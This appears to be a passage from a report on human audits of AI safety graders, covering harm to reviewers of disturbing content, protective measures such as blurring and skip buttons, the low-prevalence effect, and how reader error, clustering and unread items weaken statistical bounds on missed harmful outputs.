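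If a user describes being raped and the chatbot responds well, the grader is right to pass the conversation, but it may still upset the reviewer. It may also be about real suffering, whereas much of what a red teamer gets from a model is invented. The number of misses in a sample therefore understates how much disturbing material it contains.

Random sampling also keeps reviewers from preparing for harmful material. Some police officers have a routine before they view abuse material, or decide in advance when and where to look at it. A reviewer who has read 500 recipes and homework questions has no warning that the next output is about the abuse of a child. It isn't clear whether the surprise hurts reviewers more than the long harmless stretches help them.

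The effect on reviewers probably also depends on the subject of the audit. The moderator and police studies cover material such as violence, abuse and hate speech, and provide little evidence about technical text on weapons. A microbiologist who checks whether a laboratory method would work may find the task tedious or worrying, but there is little reason to expect the intrusive images that moderators report. Harm to reviewers therefore mainly limits audits of sexual, violent and self-harm content.

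The same employees may do several of these jobs. A safety team might spend one week on a random sample, the next on flagged conversations and the one after on red teaming. For those employees, total exposure to harmful material matters more than exposure from any one audit, and an employer that counts only the hours spent on elusion tests will underestimate the risk.

### Court cases and settlements

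Employers also face a legal risk. The best-known case is a class action by American moderators against Facebook, which agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators in four states. It set a minimum of $1,000 each, with more for people with a diagnosis such as PTSD. The case ended without a ruling on whether the work had made the moderators ill.

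In January 2024, a Spanish court ruled that a Facebook moderator's mental illness was due to work. Spence and DeMarco give this ruling as one reason why companies may prefer to keep research on their moderators private. The dispute was about whether to class the moderator's sick leave as work-related, so the court did not decide whether Facebook's parent company, Meta, owed damages. It was also a first-instance ruling, which the losing side could appeal.

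In Kenya, a former moderator sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022 over working conditions, and more than 180 others brought a second case in 2023 after losing their jobs. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it and allowed both cases to proceed, but it did not rule on whether Meta was responsible for anyone's illness. In December 2024 *The Guardian*, which Abdelkadir and colleagues quote, reported that doctors had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya. The diagnoses were evidence in the second case, and because the people diagnosed were already suing, they can't show how common PTSD is among moderators.

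Kenyan workers at Sama also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT safer. Their job was closer to an audit than most moderation is, because they read text and judged whether it was harmful. In 2023, several of them petitioned the Kenyan parliament to investigate their working conditions.

In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, in federal court in California. They allege that they had to work with disturbing prompts, including some about violence and child abuse, and that the company did too little to protect their mental health. If the contractors won, the ruling would matter to any company that pays people to read harmful AI text, including for an audit.

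## Protective measures and their effect on labels

Employers try to protect reviewers by blurring images, letting them skip material, limiting their hours, rotating them between tasks and offering counselling. There is little evidence that any of these measures prevents lasting harm, because most studies measure only how people feel right after a short task.

Measures that protect reviewers can also change the results of an audit. A blurred image is harder to judge, and a skipped output has no label unless someone else reviews it. An auditor therefore has to check how each measure affects the gold labels as well as whether it protects the reviewer.

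### Blurring and greyscale

Blurring hides details such as wounds and faces, and greyscale makes blood less vivid. Facebook lets its moderators use both, according to *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026).

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring on Google moderators doing their normal work. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which moderators found frustrating. Neither technique changed negative mood. Everyone had seen the unaltered images first, so the greyscale group may have felt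 better partly because they expected the change to help.

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six designs for displaying images to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker sorted nine images into categories such as "sex and nudity", "graphic content" and "safe". Some workers saw unblurred images, and others saw images with a fixed medium or strong blur. The rest started with a strong blur that, depending on the design, they could reduce with a slider or remove from small areas by clicking or hovering.

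Accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with the medium fixed blur than with no blur, and 27 points lower with the strong one. When workers could control the blur, they were about as accurate as people who saw the original images, and they took no longer.

The hover design also gave the best results for exhaustion. Of its users, 18% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by the work, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. The click design did worst, at 51%, perhaps because revealing enough of an image took so many clicks. However, these workers had seen only nine images and were guessing how they would feel if they did the job all day. According to Das and colleagues, the Google moderators could also hover over a blurred image to see the original, but they still disliked the blur.

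### A randomised test of image modification

Lewitzka and colleagues ran a better controlled test. In their first study, they randomly assigned 309 people to see the same 32 images blurred, in greyscale or unmodified. Twenty-four of the images were disturbing, and the rest were neutral or ambiguous. Participants acted as content moderators and decided whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's.

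The researchers measured mood and anxiety before and after the task. Participants then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily (an intrusive memory).

Mood worsened and anxiety rose by similar amounts in the unmodified, blurred and greyscale groups. Depending on the measure, the results were 17 to 25 times more likely if modification had no effect than if it had one, although these ratios rest on assumptions about how large an effect to expect. The blurred group had about 42% more intrusive memories than the unmodified group, and the greyscale group about 13% more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The memories were about equally vivid and distressing in all three groups.

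One possible explanation is that people imagine what they can't see. Participants in the blurred group said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. The study did not test whether this caused their reactions.

In the second study, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Most (255) chose unmodified images, and about half of those said they wanted to judge the images accurately. Another 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blurring. Negative mood rose slightly less among people who chose a modified format. The difference was not significant, though a small benefit remains possible. Positive mood and anxiety changed about equally whichever format people chose, and people had an average of 8.8 intrusive memories with modification and 9.2 without.

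People who had chosen modified images found their intrusive memories more distressing. The modification may not have caused this, because people who are more sensitive to disturbing images are probably more likely to choose it. Still, about two-thirds of those who chose greyscale and half of those who chose blurring said it had made the images less impactful. An employer that only asks its reviewers whether a tool helps could easily conclude that it works when it doesn't.

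Most participants were not moderators. Only 24 people in the first study and 17 in the second reported any moderation experience, and some of them may have dealt only with spam or text. Participants saw a small set of images once, and the researchers did not follow up with them. The format was the same for every image, so the researchers did not test the adjustable controls that Das and colleagues recommend.

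The paper provides even less evidence about labels. Fourteen of the images clearly broke the rules, and participants in the first study identified an average of 13.56 of them when unmodified, 13.45 when blurred and 13.43 in greyscale. The differences in the second study were just as small. But the researchers had excluded 40 people from the first study for getting a neutral or ambiguous image wrong, and 15 for getting more than three of the 14 clear violations wrong. Everyone left had therefore identified at least 11 of the 14. If blurring had caused some of the errors, the exclusions would have hidden them. The second study excluded 13 people for similar reasons.

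The researchers had also adjusted the blur until people in a pilot test could tell what the images showed. The accuracy score excluded another ten disturbing images that divided pilot participants, with between 35% and 89% calling each one a violation. The harmful images that a grader misses may well resemble those ten more than they resemble the obvious violations.

| Study | Reviewers | Wellbeing | Labels |
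|---|---|---|---|
| Karunakaran and Ramakrishan | Google moderators | Greyscale improved positive mood, blurring reduced it | Moderators still flagged the most extreme images in greyscale |
| Das and colleagues | Online workers | Some adjustable designs improved mood or reduced expected exhaustion | Fixed blur reduced accuracy, adjustable blur did not |
| Lewitzka and colleagues | Online participants, few with moderation experience | No significant benefit | Little difference on clear violations, after exclusions |

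An auditor could reasonably offer image reviewers an adjustable blur, since it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly and some people like it. A fixed blur is a bad idea if label accuracy matters. Neither kind of blur is a good reason to let someone review disturbing images for longer.

### Softened text

Chatbot audits mostly involve text, which can't be blurred in the same way. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the closest equivalent in *HateBuffer*. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean online comments, half of which were hateful. One group saw the original comments. For a second group, the software hid whom each comment was about. For a third, a language model reworded the offensive phrases. The fourth group saw comments with both changes but could click to see the original words.

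People who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, but mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, with no significant difference between groups. People who saw reworded comments took 25 to 26 minutes, compared with 18 for the originals. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time, and the effort of guessing what the writer had really said, may have cancelled out the benefit.

Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups. People who saw the originals caught 62% of the hateful comments, and those who could reveal the original words caught 71%, but this difference was not significant either. In interviews, some participants who had seen only altered comments wanted to change their decisions, often because the software had hidden a slur.

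Rewording is riskier in an audit, because the exact words may be what makes an output harmful. If a second model softens the text first, the reader is judging that model's version. In weapon instructions, changing one phrase could make a workable step look useless. An auditor could use softened text to warn readers, but should base the gold label on the original. Rewording also slows reading. At the speeds in this experiment, 3,000 short comments would take about 9 hours to read in their original form and 13 hours when reworded, and chatbot conversations are usually much longer.

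### Previews and skip buttons

A preview shows a reviewer part of an output and lets them decide whether to read the rest. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example at Anthropic. The company had collected 38,961 transcripts in which paid workers tried to make a chatbot behave badly. It then asked other people to read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, split evenly between two models.

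Three reviewers rated each transcript on a five-point scale for how successfully the red teamer had made the chatbot "say something bad". They also labelled its subject from a list of 20 topics. Before opening a transcript, they could preview it and skip to the next one.

Anthropic limited the task to a small group of workers from the freelance platform Upwork, with whom its researchers already had a closer relationship. It paid them by the hour (at least $20) so that they would not have to meet a quota. The workers and researchers shared a chat channel. Anthropic warned the workers about the content, encouraged them to take breaks and suggested switching to less harmful tasks.

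The reviewers seemed to cope well. Anthropic received 49 responses to an optional wellbeing survey from a group of 15 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and some reviewers wrote that the work was fun. But reviewers who disliked the task could stop doing it or ignore the survey. Anthropic also introduced all the measures together and had no comparison group, so the results can't show whether the preview helped. Similarly, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) did not compare the effects of individual safeguards on red teamers.

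The reviewers often disagreed about the labels. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 for the five-point ratings of the three reviewers and the original red teamer. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to a yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red teamer. The protective measures may not have contributed to this disagreement, since people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

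Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many transcripts reviewers skipped. A transcript's three ratings could therefore have come from the first three people who saw it, or from the three most willing to read it. This matters because the skipped transcripts are unlikely to be a random selection.

An auditor can keep the skip button and avoid much of this problem by recording every skip and passing the output to another qualified reader. If nobody reads it, the auditor should report it as unread. The software should also record whether a reviewer opened the full output before labelling it. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, one participant found it less stressful not to look at the original wording and revealed it only twice. A reviewer like this would label every output, but would base many of the labels on the softened version alone.

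Reviewers also need to know what they are agreeing to before they see the first preview. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) point out in *Locating Risk* that researchers have studied the risks of harmful-content work far more than how employers explain those risks.

### Exposure limits and rotation

An employer can limit how many hours a person spends on disturbing material or how many items they see. The best-known limit is the four hours a day that YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced for its moderators in 2018.

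The research on moderators does not identify four hours, or any other number, as safe. Spence and DeMarco did not ask about hours, and Gauthier and colleagues studied few people who exceeded four. Even brief exposure can temporarily affect mood. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the group that saw the original comments took 18 minutes on average, but its score for the balance of positive and negative feelings fell from 12 to about 2.

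No AI developer appears to have published a limit, in hours or items, specifically for people who read harmful model outputs. For its 2022 project, Anthropic encouraged workers to set their own schedules to limit exposure but did not recommend a number.

Without a known safe limit, some journalists who handle traumatic images watch for personal warning signs. In the method Pendse and colleagues describe, journalists learn how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, beliefs and body, and cut back when they notice a change. They might start drinking more, missing deadlines or doubting that the work has any point. This method allows for differences between people, but a reviewer who needs the money or fears losing the job may ignore the signs. A fixed limit protects that reviewer better, even if the number is partly a guess.

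A limit on hours doesn't suit a random sample well, because a reviewer could spend them all on harmless outputs. Limiting the number of disturbing items makes more sense. The employer would have to count every output that might upset a reader, including those the grader was right to pass.

Exposure limits should not make individual labels less accurate, and may improve them if people stop before they are tired. But they make the audit slower or require more readers, who may apply different standards. An auditor should therefore have several readers label some of the same outputs and check how well they agree.

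Rotation moves people between harmful material and other work, or between different kinds of harmful material. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red teamers varied projects, based on advice that managers can reduce social workers' exhaustion by giving them a mix of cases. They cite no trial of rotation among people who review AI outputs. Rotation could help reviewers stay alert, but they would have to learn new labelling rules for each subject.

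Rotation is also hard to combine with the other limits on who can review outputs. Rotating staff through CSAM reviews reduces each person's exposure but gives more people access, and American law requires companies to minimise the number of employees who can see reported images. If an expert in chemical weapons takes a break from an audit, the company may have nobody qualified to take over.

### Breaks and counselling

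Breaks are easy to provide, but what people should do during them is less clear. *Awe versus Aww* tested whether looking at baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would help over 300 experienced moderators as they judged 200 invented social media posts. The build-up of negative emotion probably cancelled most of the benefit, and those who had moderated for longer had a worse experience. Park and colleagues cite another experiment in which pleasant videos reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. Pleasant images are cheap and probably harmless, but an employer shouldn't rely on them.

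The evidence on counselling is also mixed. Pendse and colleagues describe research by Spence and colleagues in which moderators were less distressed if mental health services were available or if they talked to colleagues, but using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress. The people who seek counselling are likely to be the most distressed to begin with, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Employers that offer it may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain why moderators with access to it are less distressed.

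Many moderators don't use the counselling they are offered. Pendse and colleagues report that some worry about traumatising the counsellor, some prefer not to think about the material again, and some fear that the counsellor will tell their employer. Contractors may have no access to counselling. One moderator had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist because she lacked the necessary insurance.

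Pendse and colleagues suggest making counselling independent of the employer, being clear about confidentiality, and paying current and former moderators to support their colleagues. They also recommend exercises, such as keeping a journal, that don't require people to describe what they saw. These exercises could be particularly useful for people who review weapons content, because they may not be allowed to discuss the details with a counsellor.

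Counselling has no direct effect on labels. It could improve them indirectly by helping experienced reviewers stay in the job, but none of this research measured that.

### What AI developers say they do

Developers have said fairly little publicly about how they protect people who read harmful outputs. OpenAI's guide to working with outside red teamers, quoted by Pendse and colleagues, recommends "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent". These measures are sensible, but they are for people who attack models, which many audit readers will never do.

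Google has published wellness standards for suppliers whose staff moderate graphic, violent or sexual content for its products. It calls them minimum expectations and requires suppliers to provide safe and healthy working conditions. The standards are for content moderation, so it isn't clear whether they would cover a scientist or a safety researcher who reads chatbot conversations for an audit.

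Anthropic relies on contracts with the platforms that supply its workers. According to an automated analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 refers to wellness standards for crowd workers that these platforms must follow. The card does not explain what the standards require or how Anthropic checks that platforms comply.

Developers do not appear to publish how many hours their reviewers spend on harmful material, how often they skip it or how many become distressed. The 49 survey responses from Anthropic's 2022 project are still among the few published figures on how people feel after reading harmful model outputs.

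## How the limits make an audit smaller

The number of outputs an audit can label depends on how many readers it has, how long they work, how fast they read and how many of them read each output:

items labelled = readers × hours × items per hour ÷ readings per item

Each limit on human review lowers at least one of the first three numbers. Security clearance requirements and access restrictions reduce the number of readers, exposure limits reduce their hours, and softened text slows their reading.

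### An example with five cleared experts

In this invented example, a company that wants to audit conversations about nuclear weapons has five cleared experts, who can each spare six hours a week. Each expert reads four items an hour, and two experts read every item. Together they label 5 × 6 × 4 ÷ 2 = 60 items a week.

By the rule of three, establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items with no misses. At 60 items a week, labelling them would take 50 weeks, and by then the company will probably have replaced both the model and the grader. If the experts have only four weeks, they can label 240 items. If they find no misses, the bound is 3/240, or 1.25%, so up to 1 in 80 of the passed outputs could still be harmful.

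The company could get more from the same experts by dropping most of the second readings. Suppose each expert notices 80% of the harmful items and their errors are unrelated. Two experts together notice 96%, so reading 240 items twice is equivalent to about 230 perfect readings, while reading 480 items once is equivalent to 384. The auditor still needs a second reading of every flagged item, and of a random sample of the rest to measure how often readers disagree, but that is much less work than reading everything twice.

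### Costs per item and costs per harmful item

An expert has to spend time on every item, harmful or not, but psychological exposure and legal handling depend mainly on how many harmful items the readers find. The table compares two invented audits in which one person reads each item, at four items an hour.

| | Random sample of grader-negative outputs | Sample chosen to contain more harm |
|---|---|---|
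| Items | 3,000 | 500 |
| Share that is harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Harmful items | About 3 | 100 |
| Total reading time | 750 hours | 125 hours |
| Average reading time per harmful item | 250 hours | 75 minutes |

The random sample takes six times as long to read, but the targeted one exposes readers to over 30 times as many harmful items. Wellbeing limits therefore restrict targeted sampling and the review of flagged outputs more than they restrict a plain elusion test. Suppose a reader can read 600 short conversations a week, and the employer caps harmful ones at ten. In the random sample, the reader would find a harmful conversation less than once a week, so the cap would almost never apply. In the targeted sample, the reader would have to stop after about 50 conversations.

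Research on social media suggests how concentrated the harm in a flagged queue can be. *HateDay* (2024), which studied a representative day of posts on Twitter, estimated that in most languages, moderators who reviewed the 1% of posts that software rated most likely to be hateful would find 20–40% of all hateful posts. Such a queue contains 20 to 40 times as many hateful posts as a random sample of the same size. Many of the other posts in it are unpleasant too. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38% of the highest-scoring posts were offensive but did not attack a protected group.

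Distress is less of a concern for weapons content, but expert time is scarce. A small targeted sample can't replace the random one, even though it would save some of that time. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) explains that the usual statistical corrections work only if every document has a known, nonzero chance of being in the labelled sample, and that such a sample is expensive when the target is rare.

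A random sample is fairly safe to read, with two exceptions. The first is when the grader is poor. If 1 in 50 of the outputs it passes is harmful, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 harmful items. A rate that high could easily occur in an audit of jailbreak attempts. The auditor can limit readers' exposure by planning to read in stages. The first 300 items would contain about six misses, enough to show that the grader does far worse than 1 in 1,000, and the readers could stop there.

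The second exception is an item so severe that even one matters. A single photorealistic sexual image of a child triggers an American company's reporting and storage duties, however many harmless items surround it. One recording of real abuse might also trouble a reader for a long time.

### How often people overlook rare items

Long stretches of harmless material spare readers distress, but they also make it easier to overlook a harmful item. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched for targets in a simulated baggage check. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs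 and Breast Cancers* describes a later baggage experiment in which volunteers looked for the same 20 weapons among either 40 bags or 1,000. They missed about 20% of the weapons in the small set and 40% in the large one.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 test mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the test cases showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of what they read showed cancer, and missed 12%.

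The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study. But all six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that had been overlooked at work, so the overlooked cancers were not simply too faint to see.

Harmful outputs may make up much less than 1% of the outputs in an audit. The closest evidence on finding such rare items comes from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An elusion rate of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, is in the lower range. Auditors have more reason to be careful than players do, so they would probably spot more than 27%.

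All of these tasks involve images. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the effect with text. Participants in a simulated clerical job handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks, and the attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with content moderators or people who read chatbot outputs.

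### Why readers overlook them

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they did not become significantly worse at telling targets from other items. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that some studies with weak results went unpublished.

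The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Readers in an audit usually don't get this feedback, because nobody knows the right answer yet, so they may be less affected than people in the laboratory. In some experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and started to count borderline items as targets, which in an audit would increase the number of false misses.

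The effect can occur without feedback, though. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells and got no feedback in the main part of the task. They still overlooked 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Readers in an elusion test are in a similar position, because they know that nearly everything in the sample is harmless.

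When these students voted in groups of seven, the majority did slightly worse than individuals. If the average person is wrong more often than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. An auditor should therefore look again at anything a single reader flags, even if the others disagree.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they can correct many of the resulting errors if the software lets them. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most misses to lapses of attention. If both papers are right, two cheap measures might help a good deal: frequent breaks and a button for changing the last label.

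### Known harmful items as a remedy

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one team tried seven changes to the task. People found more rare targets only when the team inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and this also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that scattering known targets through the task helped somewhat, but mostly for the kinds of target that appeared among them.

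Epping and colleagues tried a similar remedy with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The researchers mixed in images that experts had already labelled and gave people feedback on those. When half of the expert-labelled images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms.

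The team also asked some people for a probability instead of a yes or no, and used the known images to correct the answers. With both changes, nine people's combined answers missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for plain yes-or-no labels. This worked even when only one in five of the known images was cancerous.

More false alarms are acceptable in an elusion test, because a second reader can check each flag. But the known items have to be harmful, so if an auditor added 60 of them to a random sample of 3,000, readers would see about 63 harmful items instead of three. An American company also can't safely keep a collection of CSAM images for this purpose.

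A second reading avoids that problem but takes more time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers did no better than having two people read each mammogram. *Errors in visual search* found that people overlook clearly visible targets almost at random, so another reader has a good chance of catching them. People overlook faint targets more consistently. A second reader may therefore be more useful for blatant harm that the first reader skimmed past than for a subtle weapons instruction.

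### The bound when a reader overlooks some harm

Veterinary scientists have a similar problem when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease with a test that fails to detect some infected animals. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the chance that a randomly chosen individual tests positive as

*p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp)

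Here *p* is the share that is infected, Se is the share of infected individuals that the test detects, and Sp is the share of healthy ones that it correctly clears. In an elusion test, *p* is the elusion rate and the reader is the test. If a second reader removes all the false alarms, Sp is 1 and the second term disappears. The general form of the 95% bound, which doubles for a reader who recognises only half of the harmful outputs, is then

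*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × Se)

A reader who catches 80% of the misses raises the bound from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*.

| Share of misses the reader catches | Bound from 3,000 clean readings | Clean readings needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 800 | 3,750 |
| 70% (radiologists at work) | 1 in 700 | About 4,300 |
| 27% (phone players, rarest items) | 1 in 270 | About 11,100 |

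At 60 items a week, the five experts would need more than 12 extra weeks to make up for a catch rate of 80%.

Vets build this correction into their plans. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, which covers a disease of cattle, assumes a test that detects 80% of infections. It calls for samples from 106 herds to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3.5% of herds are infected. With a perfect test, 85 herds would be enough. The report also shows how uncertain a catch rate can be, since the same test detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria and 75–80% in later field trials. At 59%, the plan would need 144 herds.

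An auditor can estimate the readers' catch rate by hiding known harmful items in the sample. If readers catch 48 of 60, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. A cautious auditor would use 68%, which makes the bound from 3,000 clean readings about 1 in 680. The known items should be as rare in the sample as is practical. The radiologists caught 88% of the cancers in the laboratory but 70% at work, so a separate test in which half the items are harmful would probably overstate the readers' catch rate.

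### Few readers with many items each

The rule of three treats every reading as independent, but one person's labels tend to resemble one another because some readers are stricter than others. If five people label 3,000 items, the audit's result depends heavily on how strict those five are.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the standard correction for animals that live in herds, which is the design effect:

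*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × ρ

For an audit, *b* is the number of items each person reads, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between readers. ρ is 0 if all readers apply the same standard, and 1 if each reader gives every item the same label but different readers give different labels. Dividing the total number of items by *D* gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent readings that would be equally informative.

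The table shows the effective size of a 3,000-item sample in which one person reads each item.

| | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 readers, 600 items each | 1,876 | 429 | 97 |
| 50 readers, 60 items each | 2,833 | 1,887 | 759 |

Even a small ρ greatly weakens the bound when each person reads hundreds of items. With five readers and a ρ of 0.01, the bound from a clean sample would be roughly 1 in 140 instead of 1 in 1,000.

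Nobody appears to have published a value of ρ for labels of harmful AI outputs. Stevenson gives 0 to 0.05 as typical for non-communicable diseases, but that range may not apply here. If half of the readers never flagged a harmless output and the other half wrongly flagged 2% of them, ρ would be about 0.01. Differences in how many misses the readers catch matter much less, because misses are rare. If half of the readers caught every miss and the rest caught 60%, an elusion rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a ρ of only about 0.00005 and a *D* of 1.03. Most of the increase in *D* therefore comes from false alarms, and checking every flag should remove much of it.

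That check does not help with a reader who flags nothing. Suppose one of the five readers clicks "harmless" 600 times without paying attention. The audit then has only 2,400 useful readings, and the true bound is 1 in 800. If the other four also find nothing, the inattentive reader's results look the same as theirs.

Auditors can add readers and give each of them fewer items when reviewing ordinary chatbot conversations, but not where the law limits who may see the material or the company can't find another cleared expert. An auditor with only five readers can at least report each person's results separately.

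## How unread items distort the result

An auditor who draws 3,000 outputs rarely gets labels for all of them. The unread outputs are more likely to be harmful than the rest, so if the auditor leaves them out when calculating the elusion rate, the grader looks better than it is.

In a hypothetical audit of 3,000 grader-negative outputs, people read 2,940, find no misses and leave 60 unread. The upper bound on the elusion rate then ranges from about 0.1% to about 2.5%, depending on what the auditor assumes about those 60.

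### Why outputs go unread

An output in the sample can go unread for several reasons:

- A filter or a colleague removes it before anyone reads it, because it might be illegal.
- It needs a cleared expert, and none is available.
- A reader skips it, and nobody else picks it up.
- It is an image in an audit that handles only text, or it is in a language that no reader knows.
- The software loses it or can't display it.

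(An image that a reader has opened and recognised as CSAM is not unread. It counts as a miss.)

Most of the reasons an item goes unread depend on what it contains. A filter removes an image because it resembles abuse material, and a reader who skips a conversation has usually seen something unpleasant in the preview. Audit teams also often can't read languages with little training data, and earlier research cited in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that models give more unsafe responses when someone translates a harmful request into one of those languages.

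In Zhou and colleagues' study, the unread items were concentrated in one category, although the reader was an AI judge rather than a person. They translated parts of 245 harmful requests, made nine versions of each, and asked the judge whether each version kept the original meaning. The judge returned an empty reply for 117 of the 2,205 versions, and 105 of those were in the chemical and biological category. That category had only 17 requests to begin with, and 14 of them dropped out of the study. The paper does not explain the empty replies, but a safety filter on the judge probably caused them. An average of the remaining results would include almost no evidence about chemical and biological weapons.

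### Missing at random

Dropping the unread items leaves the result undistorted only if they are missing at random. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines this to mean that the process that creates the gaps is statistically independent of the missing values. For an elusion test, this means a harmful output is no more likely to go unread than a harmless one.

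A server fault that deletes 40 outputs might meet this condition, but a skip button or a filter for illegal images doesn't. Manski argues that researchers can rarely assume the condition credibly outside an ideal randomised experiment, where chance alone determines which outcomes they see.

Many statisticians assume only that the gaps are random among items that look alike in the available data. An auditor could then estimate the harm in unread weapons conversations from the weapons conversations that people did read. This helps if experts ran out of time, but not if they set aside the most technical conversations for a colleague who never read them. It also can't help in the invented audit, because the readers found no misses in the 2,940 items they read, and reweighting those results still gives an estimate of zero for the other 60.

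HIV surveys have a similar problem, because people who know they are infected may avoid the test. Bärnighausen, Tanser and colleagues (2012), in *HIV status and participation in HIV surveillance*, studied 25,940 people in rural South Africa whose status they already knew from earlier surveys or clinic records. Infected people had 26% lower odds of agreeing to a new test than uninfected people, after adjusting for age, sex and year. They warn that when infection affects who takes part, filling the gaps with estimates based on age or sex does not remove the bias.

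### Splitting the elusion rate in two

The effect of the unread items follows from a simple formula. If *m* is the share of the sample that goes unread, then

elusion rate = (1 − *m*) × rate among read items + *m* × rate among unread items

The audit measures *m* and the rate among read items. It gives no information about the rate among unread items, so the auditor has to assume something about that rate.

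HIV testing data from Brazil illustrate the formula. *Transitioning from antenatal surveillance surveys to routine HIV testing* covers 36,016 pregnant women, of whom 5,428 (15%) refused the routine HIV test. A separate survey had tested all of them, so the researchers also knew the refusers' status. HIV prevalence was 0.33% among women who took the routine test and 0.59% among those who refused. The formula gives 0.85 × 0.33% + 0.15 × 0.59%, or about 0.37%, which matches the figure for the whole group. Leaving out the refusers would have understated prevalence by about 11%.

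That is a modest error, because refusers were less than twice as likely to have HIV. In an audit, the gap between read and unread outputs could be far wider. If 1 in 1,000 read outputs and 1 in 10 unread ones are harmful, the unread ones are 100 times as likely to be harmful. Even a small unread share can then contain most of the harmful outputs.

### One sample, three bounds

In the invented audit, *m* is 60/3,000, or 2%. All 2,940 read items were clean, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,940, or 0.102%, on the rate among them. The auditor can then complete the formula in different ways.

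| Assumption about the 60 unread items | Calculation | Upper bound | What the auditor has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They resemble the read items | 3/2,940 | About 0.10% | Nobody left an item unread because of its content |
| One in ten is harmful | 0.98 × 0.102% + 0.02 × 10% | About 0.3% | The figure of one in ten is right, or too high |
| All are harmful | 60 misses in 3,000 | About 2.5% | Nothing about the unread items |

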